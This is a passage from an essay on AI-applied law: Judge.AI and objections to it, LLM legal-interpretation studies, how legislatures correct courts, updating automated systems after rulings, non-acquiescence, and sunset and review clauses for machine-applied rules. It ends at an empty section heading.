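Human judges make law unpredictable because they have biases, make mistakes, and disagree about words with no settled meaning, such as "reasonable". Textualism tries to reduce the bias. Judge.AI would also remove the disagreement, because one judge would decide every case by the same method. Kieffaber even says that Judge.AI could flip a coin when a statute has no clear meaning, as long as it announces the result in advance and sticks to it.

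Such a system would avoid some of the French problems. Judge.AI never refers a question to the legislature, so nobody waits for a judgment. Legislators can correct its answers for the future, and people can find out how the law applies to them before they act. Questions from the public would also reveal faults in a statute early, perhaps before anyone had suffered from them. Kieffaber imagines volunteers using AI to search for loopholes and reporting them to the legislature. He expects a "culture of amendment", in which legislators fix statutes constantly because they can no longer leave that to judges.

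He argues only that a consistent textualist has no grounds to reject the system, not that the system would be good. He concedes that judge-made rules may be better, because judges see how a rule has worked in a real case while legislators have to guess. He also accepts that the machine would enforce a cruel law exactly as written.

### Objections to Judge.AI

Many textualists will deny that predictability is their only aim. Kieffaber dismisses democracy as a separate aim because a majority can vote for anything, including tyranny. But people can value having an equal say in making the rules even if the majority sometimes chooses badly. Anyone who values that has a reason to object to the coin, since nobody voted for its result.

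The coin also undermines the claim that legislators write all the law. Suppose a statute bans vehicles from parks, someone asks about electric scooters, and the coin comes up "vehicle". Scooters are then illegal in every park until the legislature amends the statute. After thousands of such answers, the machine would have written the parts of the law that legislators hadn't thought about. Kieffaber replies that a statute so vague is a bad law, and that enforcing it literally will push legislators to fix it. That may work for scooters, because their riders will complain, but it may work less well for a benefit rule that affects a few hundred people.

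Case law would probably return as well. To treat a second scooter rider like the first, the machine has to store its earlier answer or reliably reproduce it. When someone asks about an electric wheelchair, it has to decide whether its answer about scooters also applies. Lawyers do the same with precedents. Kieffaber accepts that the machine might use past decisions as a memory aid, but thinks they would have no force of their own. But they would have the same effect as precedents, and people would need to read them to see how the law was developing.

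Coan and Surden (2024) make a more general objection in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*. They argue that AI moves the moral and political judgment in legal decisions to other steps, such as choosing the model, wording the question, or giving instructions about how to interpret, but does not remove it. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment".

They asked two models whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to lodge soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent, would stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT said it would not, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude said it would, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Neither model was told whether to read the text literally or by its purpose, so each in effect made that choice itself.

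The researchers then had the models decide two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. When the researchers specified no method of interpretation, both models followed the existing precedents. When told to use originalism, which looks to what a text meant when people adopted it, both overruled those precedents. Both also changed their answers when the researchers presented standard counterarguments.

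These were 2024 models, and current ones may change their answers less readily when challenged. A government could also fix the model, the method and the wording of every question. That would satisfy Kieffaber, who wants a stable answer more than a correct one. But different methods would still give different results, which is Coan and Surden's main point. Whoever wrote the instruction to use originalism would have decided both cases, and many others, in a single sentence. If legislators are to make all the law, they need to debate and vote on that sentence instead of leaving it to a ministry or a vendor.

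### How often legislatures correct courts

Kieffaber's system depends on legislators acting quickly, and he admits that the US Congress would be "woefully ill-equipped" if the country switched to it tomorrow. The best evidence on this is how often Congress passes laws to override the Supreme Court's reading of a statute.

The law professor Richard Hasen counted these overrides in *End of the Dialogue?* (2013). Each two-year Congress passed an average of 12 between 1975 and 1990, 5.8 between 1991 and 2000, and 2.8 between 2001 and 2012. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge used a broader definition and found more in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014). They put the peak in the 1990s, but agreed that the number fell steeply after 1998. Hasen blames political polarisation, which makes it harder to assemble bipartisan majorities.

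Members of Congress may be content with most of the Court's readings, so a low count of overrides does not prove that Congress is incapable. But overriding a decision is easier than resolving a new question, because the Court has already found the question, heard both sides and published its reasons, often with a dissent that suggests the alternative. A legislature that had to answer every doubt would do that work itself. Hasen's last figure comes to 1.4 overrides a year, whereas the Supreme Court decides dozens of cases a year and lower courts interpret statutes every day.

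Eavesdropping law shows how a legislative answer can raise new questions. In *Olmstead*, the Supreme Court remarked that Congress could keep wiretap evidence out of federal trials. In 1934 Congress made it illegal to intercept a telephone call and disclose what was said. The government argued that the ban did not apply to its own agents, but the Court held in 1937 that it did. In *Goldman*, the Court held that the ban did not cover a listening device agents had used, because the device intercepted nothing on the wire. Congress did not pass a law covering both wiretaps and listening devices until 1968, the year after *Katz*.

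Legislatures in parliamentary systems can be much faster, because the government usually controls a majority. In May 2006 Britain's top court limited the compensation that people with an asbestos cancer could recover from any one employer. Parliament reversed the ruling within three months and treated the new rule as having always applied. The victims were dying, and unions and newspapers supported them.

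Motorists have waited longer. In 2019 Parliament passed an act requiring a code of practice for private parking companies. The government published a code in 2022 that would have capped many charges at £50, then withdrew it a few months later when parking companies challenged it in court. It began a new consultation in July 2025, more than six years after the act.

Machines would do better than judges at applying the legislature's answer. In *After the Override* (2017), Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss found that judges cite a precedent much less after the Supreme Court overrules it, but only slightly less after Congress overrides it. Some citations after an override are legitimate, because Congress may replace only part of a ruling. But others evidently come from judges who missed the change, a mistake that a program using the amended statute would avoid.

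### What AI drafting could speed up

AI could help legislators by drafting an amendment in minutes and checking it against the rest of the statute book. It could also apply the draft to 10,000 past claims and list those whose outcomes would change. Legislators have seldom had that information before a vote, and it would reduce the advantage of hindsight that Kieffaber concedes to judges. But such a test can't show how people will behave once the rule has changed, or which of the new results are fair.

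Drafting is also only a small part of passing a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines in every area of law send the legislature 5,000 questions a year and each needs an hour of debate. A chamber that sits for eight hours on 150 days has 1,200 hours for all its business. Even if AI made the drafting instant and the chamber spent all its time on these questions, leaving none for budgets or new policies, it would answer only about a quarter of them.

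Legislators could save time by approving drafts with little debate, but they might then stop reading them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance seems to have been harmless, but the vote shows that a legislature can approve a text without knowing that a machine wrote it.

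The other way to save time is to delegate. The US Congress passed 274 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined, while federal agencies issued about 3,000 final rules a year. A legislature could likewise let a committee or commission answer the questions referred by the machines and keep only a power to object. The British Parliament already handles thousands of regulations this way. Many become law unless either house votes against them within about 40 days, which the House of Commons last did in 1979.

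## Putting a human ruling into the automated system

Whether judges, legislators or a committee answer a legal question, most people with a claim will see no difference until somebody updates the software to apply the answer.

### Five steps

*Sturgeon*, the 2009 ruling that gave airline passengers compensation for arriving at least three hours late, shows how much work a change can take. If software had been deciding these claims, somebody would have had to:

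1. find the decisions affected, meaning pending claims and past refusals for delays of three hours or more;
2. turn the ruling into a coded rule, an instruction or training data;
3. test for side effects;
4. set a start date; and
5. reopen past cases where the law requires it.

A good way to test for side effects is to run old claims through both versions of the software and check every result that changes. Suppose the ruling should change 900 of 10,000 past results, but the new version changes 1,150. Someone then has to explain the other 250. Perhaps the software now compensates passengers whose flights left late but arrived on time.

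When a ruling takes effect and whether it reopens past cases are legal questions. When the Court of Justice interprets a law, it normally states what the law has meant all along, so *Sturgeon* applied to flights from 2005, when the regulation took effect. Airlines later asked the Court to limit the ruling to future flights, and in 2012 it refused. Passengers could therefore claim for old flights if the national time limit had not run out, but those who had already lost in a final judgment generally could not sue again.

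### Coded rules, retrieval and retraining

A coded rule is the easiest kind to update, because a programmer can add a condition with a date and anyone can read the result. But few rulings can be reduced to a figure such as a number of hours.

Programmers can also code the relations between precedents. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) define when one case overrules another. The earlier case must be relevant to the later one, and the later court must decide the opposite way and have the power to overrule the earlier court. The earlier case then stops binding anyone. This definition works for *Katz*, which came out the opposite way from *Goldman* on similar facts. But it misses the change in *Beavis*, because the top court replaced the usual test and still enforced the charge, as it had enforced another in *Dunlop* (1915) a century earlier.

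Language models can instead use retrieval, which means looking up the current law each time they decide. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested this on German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025, a few weeks after the law stopped requiring a signed letter. It was one of 115 questions about changes made after the models' training data ended.

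| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1, right outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statute database filtered by date | 83% | 83–87% |

Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question without retrieval. With the database, about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning, so many of the right outcomes still rested on flawed arguments. Accuracy fell substantially without the date filter, which mattered more than the search method.

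Models can also apply a new law too widely. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from 2022–2024, after a new Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. Older law still governed many of these disputes because the events had happened before the change. The models had to identify which provisions applied, and in which version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when the old law did. Most of their errors came from applying the new code to events that predated it.

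Every model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when asked in the abstract which law covers which events. A short hint about the issue raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 16% even with a stronger hint. Telling models to reason for longer rarely helped. Current models may do better than those in either study, but a court should test for both mistakes, because a system can fail to apply an update to new claims or wrongly apply it to old ones.

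Ordinary code can compare dates reliably, so it makes sense for code to select the version of the law and for the model to apply it. Someone still has to decide which date counts. In a dispute over a loan guarantee, for example, it might be the day the guarantor signed or the day the borrower stopped paying.

Both studies tested changes to statutes. Rulings are harder to handle in one respect. *Sturgeon* did not change the regulation's wording, so a database that supplied the correct version would have supplied the same text before and after the ruling. The database would also need to include the ruling, linked to the provision it interprets.

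The third method is to retrain the model. Ovcharov's Ukrainian experiment showed that this can work without loss of accuracy on older cases. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, which leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trained components as the law changes. But training needs examples, and on the day of a ruling no court has yet applied it, so somebody has to write them. The model may then generalise from these examples in ways the writer did not intend. No one can read the new rule in the model's weights, as they could in a line of code or a retrieved judgment.

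### How far a ruling reaches

*Sturgeon* did not define when a flight arrives. In 2012 a Germanwings plane touched down in Cologne two hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position five minutes later. A passenger, Ronny Henning, claimed compensation, and in 2014 the Court of Justice held that a flight arrives when the first door opens. A programmer updating the software in 2009 would have had to choose between touchdown, parking and the door. For five years that choice would have settled every claim close to the three-hour limit, probably without anyone outside the project knowing.

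*Beavis* leaves even more room, because the court applied a very general test to one £85 charge at one retail park. Someone could write the ruling into the software in at least three ways:

| Instruction | £100 charge at the same retail park | £85 charge at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Allow charges up to £85 at free retail car parks with clear signs | Human decides | Human decides |
| Allow charges up to £85 at any private car park with clear signs | Human decides | Allowed |
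| Allow any charge that is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | Model decides | Model decides |

A lawyer could defend any of the three readings of the judgment, but in a single national system, whoever writes the update chooses which reading applies to everyone from the first day.

The narrowest instruction is the safest default, because it leaves similar cases to judges. But it costs more, and it can be unfair when a ruling benefits claimants, since people just outside its exact facts have to wait. It also gives an agency that dislikes a ruling a respectable way to limit its effect.

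### Social Security's non-acquiescence

In the 1980s the US Social Security Administration openly limited court rulings it disliked to the cases that produced them. In 1980, according to the law review note *Nonacquiescence*, Congress ordered regular reviews of whether people on disability benefits still qualified. By early 1984 the agency had told nearly half a million people that their benefits would end. Officials often made them prove their disability again, without asking whether their health had improved.

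The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the agency needed evidence of improvement. The agency obeyed in the cases it had lost but told its staff to disregard the rulings in all others. This non-acquiescence applied even inside the court's own territory, so Californians would get the court's rule only if they could afford to sue. Later, after *Sykes*, the agency followed the ruling throughout the circuit that made it, but not elsewhere.

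In the class action *Lopez v. Heckler*, a federal judge in Los Angeles ordered the agency in 1983 to follow the Ninth Circuit and to resume payments to people it had cut off. Justice Rehnquist of the Supreme Court suspended the payment part of the order while the case was on appeal. In 1984 Congress settled the main question by generally requiring evidence of medical improvement before the agency could end benefits, but it dropped a House proposal to restrict non-acquiescence itself.

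In *Stieberger*, a parallel case in New York, a court issued an order against the practice in 1985, but an appeals court lifted it in 1986. The Social Security Forum, a newsletter for claimants' representatives, quotes a statement from the government's own lawyers at the US Attorney's Office, then under Rudy Giuliani, that no federal agency could refuse to follow the circuit's clear rulings. A 1992 settlement ended the case and let many New Yorkers have old benefit denials reconsidered.

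Estreicher and Revesz (1989), in *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies*, gave the practice a limited defence. They argued that an agency administering a national programme may keep its own policy where courts have not yet ruled. Within a circuit that has ruled against it, the agency may keep the policy only temporarily, while it makes reasonable efforts to persuade the courts to accept its view. If the agency had to comply at once, the first appeals court to rule against it could break up a uniform national policy before other courts had considered it.

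Diller and Morawetz (1990), in *Intracircuit Nonacquiescence and the Breakdown of the Rule of Law*, replied that the practice violated the separation of powers and treated people unequally. Both had represented the claimants in *Stieberger*, but their point about inequality is hard to answer. Few people whose benefits have stopped can wait for an agency to finish persuading the courts. Automation also weakens the argument for uniform rules, since a program can apply one rule in California and another in Texas without extra staff training. Human officials might resist an instruction to ignore a court, but a program would follow it in every case.

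In the mid-1980s the agency began publishing "acquiescence rulings", which explain how staff must apply an appeals court's decision within that circuit. Regulations issued in 1990 and revised in 1998 set out the procedure. The agency should normally release a ruling within 120 days of receiving the court's decision. A person whose claim it decided in the meantime can ask for a new decision by showing that the ruling could change the result. The agency must notify the people it has identified as possibly affected. If the agency wants to argue the issue in court again, it must announce that publicly and meet set conditions.

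This is close to the process an automated system needs, except that the losing party still writes the update. After *Sykes*, the agency's acquiescence ruling let staff rely on one of its own policy statements instead of a vocational expert if the statement explained how the claimant's limitation affected the available jobs. In *Allen v. Barnhart* (2005), the Third Circuit accepted this in principle but sent the claim back because the policy statement did not clearly cover the claimant's limitations. The question of what *Sykes* required took about five years to return to the court that decided it.

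### Provisional tax assessments in Germany

Section 165 of the German Fiscal Code lets tax offices issue a provisional assessment while a top court considers whether a tax law is valid, or while the Federal Fiscal Court, the highest tax court, considers how to interpret one. The office must state in the notice which point is provisional and why. If the court rules for taxpayers, the office can correct the assessment without each taxpayer having to object, and the usual time limit for doing so does not expire until at least two years after the uncertainty ends.

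The finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) decides centrally which questions get this treatment. Its letter to the state tax authorities, *Vorläufige Steuerfestsetzung im Hinblick auf anhängige Musterverfahren* (2025), lists the basic tax-free allowance, allowances for children, limits on deducting losses from shares, and a surcharge on income tax. Every income tax assessment from 2023 onward had to carry a note on the basic allowance. Software can add such a note to millions of assessments, including those no official reads.

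Taxpayers usually still have to pay in the meantime. If a taxpayer objects to a point on the list, the office can settle the objection by reissuing the notice as provisional with the same amount due, as Bremen's *Renewed ("changed") tax assessment without change in amount* explains. The arrangement carries little risk for taxpayers. PwC Deutschland's *No amendment of tax assessment in case of conflict* (2025) reports that the top tax court ruled that an office cannot raise the bill by relying on a provisional note about conflict with higher-ranking law.

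Closing the cases can be just as quick. In March 2026 a single order from the state finance ministries, the *Allgemeinverfügung* (Oberste Finanzbehörden der Länder, 2026), rejected every pending objection to the 6% interest rate used to value company pension obligations. Taxpayers have a year from its publication in the official tax gazette to sue. A long deadline makes sense when people are notified through a gazette, but an automated system could also write to each of them.

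### Orders not to apply a ruling

The German ministry also decides whether tax offices apply a court ruling to other taxpayers. A Federal Fiscal Court judgment binds only the parties. Tax offices apply it to everyone else once the ministry publishes it in the gazette, but the ministry sometimes attaches an order not to apply it beyond the case.

These orders are rare. The Bundesregierung's *Nichtanwendung von Urteilen des Bundesfinanzhofs* (2009), a federal government answer to members of parliament, counts 20 between October 2005 and June 2009, against 1,237 decisions the court had marked for publication. Thirteen of the 20 went against taxpayers, four went in their favour, and the effect of the other three varied from case to case, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Der Nichtanwendungserlass im Steuerrecht* (2009), a parliamentary research paper.

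Delays in publication affected more rulings. Of the 1,118 relevant decisions sent to the ministry by the end of 2008, 116 were still awaiting agreement with the states in mid-2009, and the oldest dated from December 2005. Critics say that, in practice, this means the rulings are not applied, because officials do not apply a judgment to other cases until the gazette publishes it. The government disagrees, and it sometimes postpones publication because it is waiting for related cases or revising conflicting instructions.

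The government defends the orders by saying they give the court a chance to reconsider. This defence has some merit, since the court changed its own position in 60 published decisions over the same period. A system that loaded every ruling immediately and permanently would leave no room for such disagreement. But taxpayers bear the cost while the disagreement lasts. In June 2019 the court exempted certain partnership income from local trade tax. The states ordered their offices in 2020 not to apply the ruling generally, and withdrew the order only in November 2025, as WTS's *TAX WEEKLY # 38* (2025) reports. The ruling then applied to all open cases, but this did not help partnerships whose assessments had become final.

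An order in taxpayers' favour raises a different problem, because nobody affected has a reason to challenge it. CMS's *Nichtanwendungserlass* reports that in 2018 the ministry declined to apply two judgments generally, after the court had held that the ministry lacked the legal authority for a tax concession to struggling companies. The Bundesregierung's *Nichtanwendungserlasse des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen in der 19. Wahlperiode* (2019) records that all four orders issued between October 2017 and November 2019 favoured taxpayers, and the government thought it unlikely that anyone had objected. A system that relies on complaints to show that it has not been updated will miss such cases.

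Provisional assessments could protect taxpayers while the ministry and the court disagree, but the Fiscal Code partly leaves the ministry in control of these assessments too. When the dispute is about what a tax law means, the uncertainty legally ends only once it is clear that the judgment applies beyond the case it decided.

### Control, deadlines and suspension

An agency that has lost a case should not have the final say on how its software applies the ruling. It will usually have to draft the update, because it knows the system, but the other side and an independent body should see the draft. The court itself could approve the wording. Judges may reasonably hesitate, since this would mean ruling on cases nobody has argued before them. They might therefore approve only a narrow version and leave similar cases for later.

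The approved version should go into a public record with the ruling it implements, its author, its start date and the results that changed in testing. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen already publishes part of this information in *Anwendung neuer BFH-Entscheidungen* (2023), which lists judgments that tax offices are about to apply generally. Each automated decision should also identify the version that produced it. German critics of non-application orders have also asked for a warning on the tax notice when the office is departing from a judgment, and a similar warning could have helped people who received Robodebt notices.

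A deadline needs a consequence if the agency misses it. Social Security's 120-day deadline does not apply if the government seeks further review or needs longer to consult other departments, and nothing happens automatically when the agency is late. With software, a legislature could require the system to stop making final decisions on the disputed point if nobody has approved an update after 120 days, so that delay would burden the agency too.

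The system could still make provisional decisions, but which ones are acceptable depends on the claim. A parking company that collected £85 on each of the 147,000 claims in the earlier estimate would hold about £12.5 million. It might spend the money or go bankrupt before the ruling, so motorists should pay into a court account. Disability claimants need money to live on while they wait, so the system should usually keep paying their benefits provisionally. In 1983 Congress let people whose disability benefits were ending keep receiving them during much of the appeal, though they might have to repay the money if they lost. An eviction is hard to reverse, so it should wait until the ruling.

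Courts also need the power to suspend a rule while they are still deciding whether it is lawful. A legislature should grant this power expressly, because courts may not otherwise have it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot issue orders that protect everyone affected by a policy when a narrower order would fully protect the people suing. Class actions remain available, but they take time to organise.

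The software must record which rule each decision relied on, so that a judge can suspend a disputed rule without shutting down the whole court. Unjustified suspensions would also do harm, because a company with a good case might settle for a small sum rather than wait. Before suspending a rule, the judge should therefore consider whether provisional decisions would be enough. Any suspension should come up for renewal after a few weeks, with both sides heard.

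## Expiry dates and compulsory review of machine-applied rules

A rule can expire on a set date unless someone extends it, just as a suspension lapses unless a judge renews it. A legislature can also order a review by a certain date, or replace the whole system every few years. These designs don't require a litigant, so the review falls due even if every motorist pays the £85 and nobody objects.

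In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every law should expire after about 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because people who profit from an old law can often block its repeal. Madison answered that nobody could plan around laws that might lapse, and that rival interests would fight over every renewal.

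| Design | What triggers review | Who acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A set date | The legislature or agency that made the rule | The rule ends |
| Review clause without expiry | A set date | Usually the agency that applies the rule | The rule continues |
| Scheduled replacement | The end of the system's term | A panel or a purchasing body | The old system stays, or people take over its cases |

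### Replacing the system every few years

Volokh proposes three-year terms for AI judges, partly because computers improve at about that pace. Human judges have life tenure so that they don't decide cases with their next job in mind, a concern that doesn't apply to software. The people who run the contest to choose the machines would bring in new values, and they might serve staggered 18-year terms so that the panel changes slowly enough to resist a passing public mood. Volokh suggests that machines chosen this way could reflect current attitudes better than human judges, who tend to keep the values they grew up with.

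With nine panel members, one would be replaced every two years, and new members would form a majority in eight to ten years, much less than the 39 years between *Olmstead* and *Katz*. But the panel compares opinions on test cases that somebody has to choose, and nobody would choose a case about a microphone on a phone booth unless they already doubted the old rule. The rival systems would also have been trained on the same precedents, so they might all give the old answer.

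Replacing a system can also change results that nobody meant to change. If a new system decides 2% of 100,000 annual claims differently from the old one, 2,000 people a year get a different result even though no court or legislature decided they should. As with any update, the court could first run old claims through both versions and show the panel where the results differ. The claims with different results would also make good test cases.

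Crootof wants regular retraining on new data, some form of planned obsolescence, and a dedicated budget for both. The budget may matter most, since the Social Security Administration stretched its latest job survey to eight years to save money. Retraining helps only if the new data include new human decisions, because otherwise the system learns mostly from its own earlier decisions.

### Calabresi's proposal for outdated statutes

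Guido Calabresi, then a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, proposed a different remedy in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). A top court can overrule its own outdated precedents, but it has to apply an outdated statute until the legislature changes it, which may never happen. Calabresi thought judges were already getting around this by straining a statute's words or stretching the constitution. He preferred to let courts openly revise or set aside a statute that no longer fitted the surrounding law and probably lacked majority support. The legislature could reverse the court by passing the statute again.

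A court could also threaten to revise the statute unless legislators reviewed it. Neely (1982), in *Obsolete Statutes, Structural Due Process, and the Power of Courts*, described this as a power to demand a second legislative look. Calabresi preferred such case-by-case judgments to sunset laws, which end good and bad statutes alike on an arbitrary date. Jack Davies, a Minnesota state senator, had earlier proposed letting courts treat any statute like a precedent once it was more than 20 years old.

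The obvious objection is that this is undemocratic, since judges would be guessing how legislators would vote, and a legislature too divided to repeal a statute may also be too divided to restore one. Calabresi's design also needs a litigant to bring the case, so judges could have the authority to change a rule without anyone noticing the problem. Machines could help with his first condition by searching the statute book for newer laws that treat similar situations differently. The second requires a political judgment, which a legislature would have little reason to give to software.

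### Sunset laws in American states

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. Most of these laws put expiry dates on agencies, such as the boards that license barbers or plumbers. About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990, mainly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few sizable agencies.

Texas has kept up its compulsory reviews. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own staff, reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, holds hearings and drafts a bill. Since 1977 the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more. It has also changed many of the agencies it renewed, so renewal there is often more than a formality.

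In Texas, expiry dates have also given politicians leverage. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill to renew several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, to force a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session and legislators renewed the agencies, but the bill on toilets failed. In 2019 the legislature went home without renewing the plumbing board. Plumbers warned that nobody would be able to license them, and the governor kept the board open by using emergency powers that were still in force after a hurricane.

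### Australia's ten-year rule

Australia puts expiry dates on the rules themselves. Under a 2003 act, most regulations and other instruments made by the federal government lapse on the first 1 April or 1 October after they have been registered for ten years. Parliament receives a list of the instruments due to lapse 18 months beforehand. The attorney-general can postpone an expiry date by up to two years, or align the dates of related instruments so that they can be reviewed together.

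An agency that wants to keep an expiring rule has to make it again, and either house of parliament can usually strike down the new version. The agency may copy out the old text, but the deadline gives it an occasion to fix problems. In 2018, for example, Australia's human rights commission found that an insurer had discriminated against a man by withdrawing a job offer over his convictions for child abuse material. The regulations behind that finding dated from 1989 and were due to expire in October 2019. When the government replaced them, it limited the protection against discrimination to criminal records that are irrelevant to the job. The dispute had exposed the problem, and the government was already redrafting the regulations because they were due to expire.

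### Reviews that nobody has to finish

The main American example of review without expiry is section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. It requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, each rule with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. Agencies must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made, and how far technology and economic conditions have changed, which are sensible questions for a machine-applied rule too.

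Compliance has been poor. American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* blames vague definitions, the small share of rules covered, and the lack of consequences for agencies that skip a review. Agencies largely decide which rules count. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that in a sample of rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, agencies certified that 73% would not significantly affect small organisations. Certified rules normally never come up for section 610 review. Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* reports that some agencies have argued that any burden came from the underlying statute, not their rule. Others told the office that publishes the review notices that they disagreed with the GAO about what the law required.

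The GAO found in 2007 that agencies' voluntary reviews changed rules more effectively than compulsory ones did. This doesn't prove that compulsory reviews fail, because agencies probably choose to review the rules they already want to change, which are also the rules that least need a compulsory review.

In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, the health department tried to add a penalty for missed reviews. Its SUNSET rule would have automatically repealed most of the department's regulations unless officials reviewed them within five years and every ten years after that (Daily Intake, *SUNSET Rule Withdrawn*, 2022). The rule would have affected more than 17,000 regulations, according to McGuireWoods' *HHS Draws Curtain on the Healthcare Regulatory SUNSET Final Rule*. To review them all in five years, officials would have had to complete about 3,400 a year,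 or 14 every working day.

Opponents sued before the rule took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services (2022) postponed it until September 2022 and withdrew it before then, so no regulation ever expired under it. The department withdrew the rule partly because the original analysis had greatly understated the staff time it would need.

### The 2025 order on energy rules

Another attempt came in a presidential order of 9 April 2025, the White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which covers ten agencies that regulate energy and the environment. It told them to put a one-year expiry date on existing regulations under listed statutes, and a date no more than five years away on new ones. Before a rule expires, the agency must invite comments on its costs and benefits. It can then extend the rule by up to five years at a time, as often as it likes.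 Amending a rule does not change its expiry date, so an agency can't use a minor amendment to avoid a full review. The order exempts permit systems that a statute authorises, and it applies only as far as other law allows.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, used those limits to shorten its list. It reasoned that it could not let a rule expire if it needed the rule to carry out its legal duties. This left 53 regulations, as Gibson Dunn's *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations* (2025) explains. The commission's notice, *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025), describes them as outdated, seldom used or duplicative. One covered a transition that ended in 2005, another required paper copies of maps, and 17 dealt with petitions under provisions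 that Congress had repealed. The commission took one provision off the list after an objection, and the rest were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless it extended them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's expiry dates took effect in January 2026, and the rules on its list will expire on 8 January 2027 unless it extends them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). After serious objections, the commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) removed from the list one rule, which makes reactor designers assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The commission later gave that rule an expiry date in April 2027, according to the website Avi-Go.

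The Energy Department proposed expiry dates for 21 parts of its regulations, including those on research misconduct and the protection of contractors' employees. Critics objected that a rule could lapse even if the department never held the promised comment period. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the measure in July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, but an identical proposal was still pending.

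So the order applied mostly to rules that hardly anyone used, at least at the energy commission. This was probably responsible, since letting important rules lapse by default could have caused harm. But the rules the commission considered essential escaped compulsory review, and some of them may need it most. An operator of automated courts could make the same choice by attaching expiry dates to obscure provisions and exempting the rule that decides most of its claims.

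### Renewal by habit

Legislators may keep renewing a rule because it is good or because nobody checked whether it was. The Voting Rights Act shows that the two are hard to tell apart even when legislators work hard. In 1965 Congress required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. It chose them using a formula based on literacy tests and low voter turnout. The requirement was temporary, and Congress renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006.

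Before renewing the Voting Rights Act in 2006, Congress compiled a record of more than 15,000 pages. The House passed the bill by 390 votes to 33, and the Senate by 98 to 0. Yet the formula that determined which jurisdictions were covered still relied on data from 1972 and earlier. Congress had examined whether discrimination continued, but it kept the existing list of jurisdictions, which would have been very awkward to renegotiate. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by 5 votes to 4, holding that it no longer reflected current conditions. The majority invited Congress to write another, but Congress has not done so.

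The result closely resembles Calabresi's second look, although the Court relied on the constitution, which he had hoped to avoid, and the dissenters thought Congress had done its job. It also supports the worry about divided legislatures, because once the formula was gone, the people who wanted no formula only had to block a new one.

Tracking what happens to rules after renewal is a better test of whether a review was serious than counting how many rules it changed, because a good set of rules needs few changes. If courts or legislators overturn many rules within two or three years of a review that approved them, the reviewers are missing things. A serious review should also hear from an opponent of the rule and record which facts would have led to a different answer.

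### Review duties for automated systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, is among the oldest policies requiring review of government algorithms. Before a federal agency launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four risk levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The agency must monitor results and update the assessment when the system changes, but the system does not switch off if the agency fails to do so.

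Officials at first had to review the directive itself every six months. They later lengthened the interval to two years, which suggests that six months was too short to learn anything from the previous version.

A register published in 2024 by researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario provides some evidence about compliance. It lists 303 automated tools that the federal government had used or tested, but at the time agencies had published only about 18 assessments. Many of the tools make no decisions about individuals or predate the directive, so the gap overstates the number of breaches, but nobody outside government can tell by how much.

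New York City's law on automated hiring tools comes closer to an expiry date. Employers may not use certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does, which is the same freedom that section 610 gives agencies. An employer with no report may therefore be breaking the law, or the law may not apply to it.

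US federal guidance of April 2025 gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it, though an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

These duties cover accuracy, bias, security and notice to the people affected, but none requires a review of whether the rule a system applies is still a good one. A system could therefore pass every review while applying an outdated rule accurately and evenly.

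### How long the interval should be

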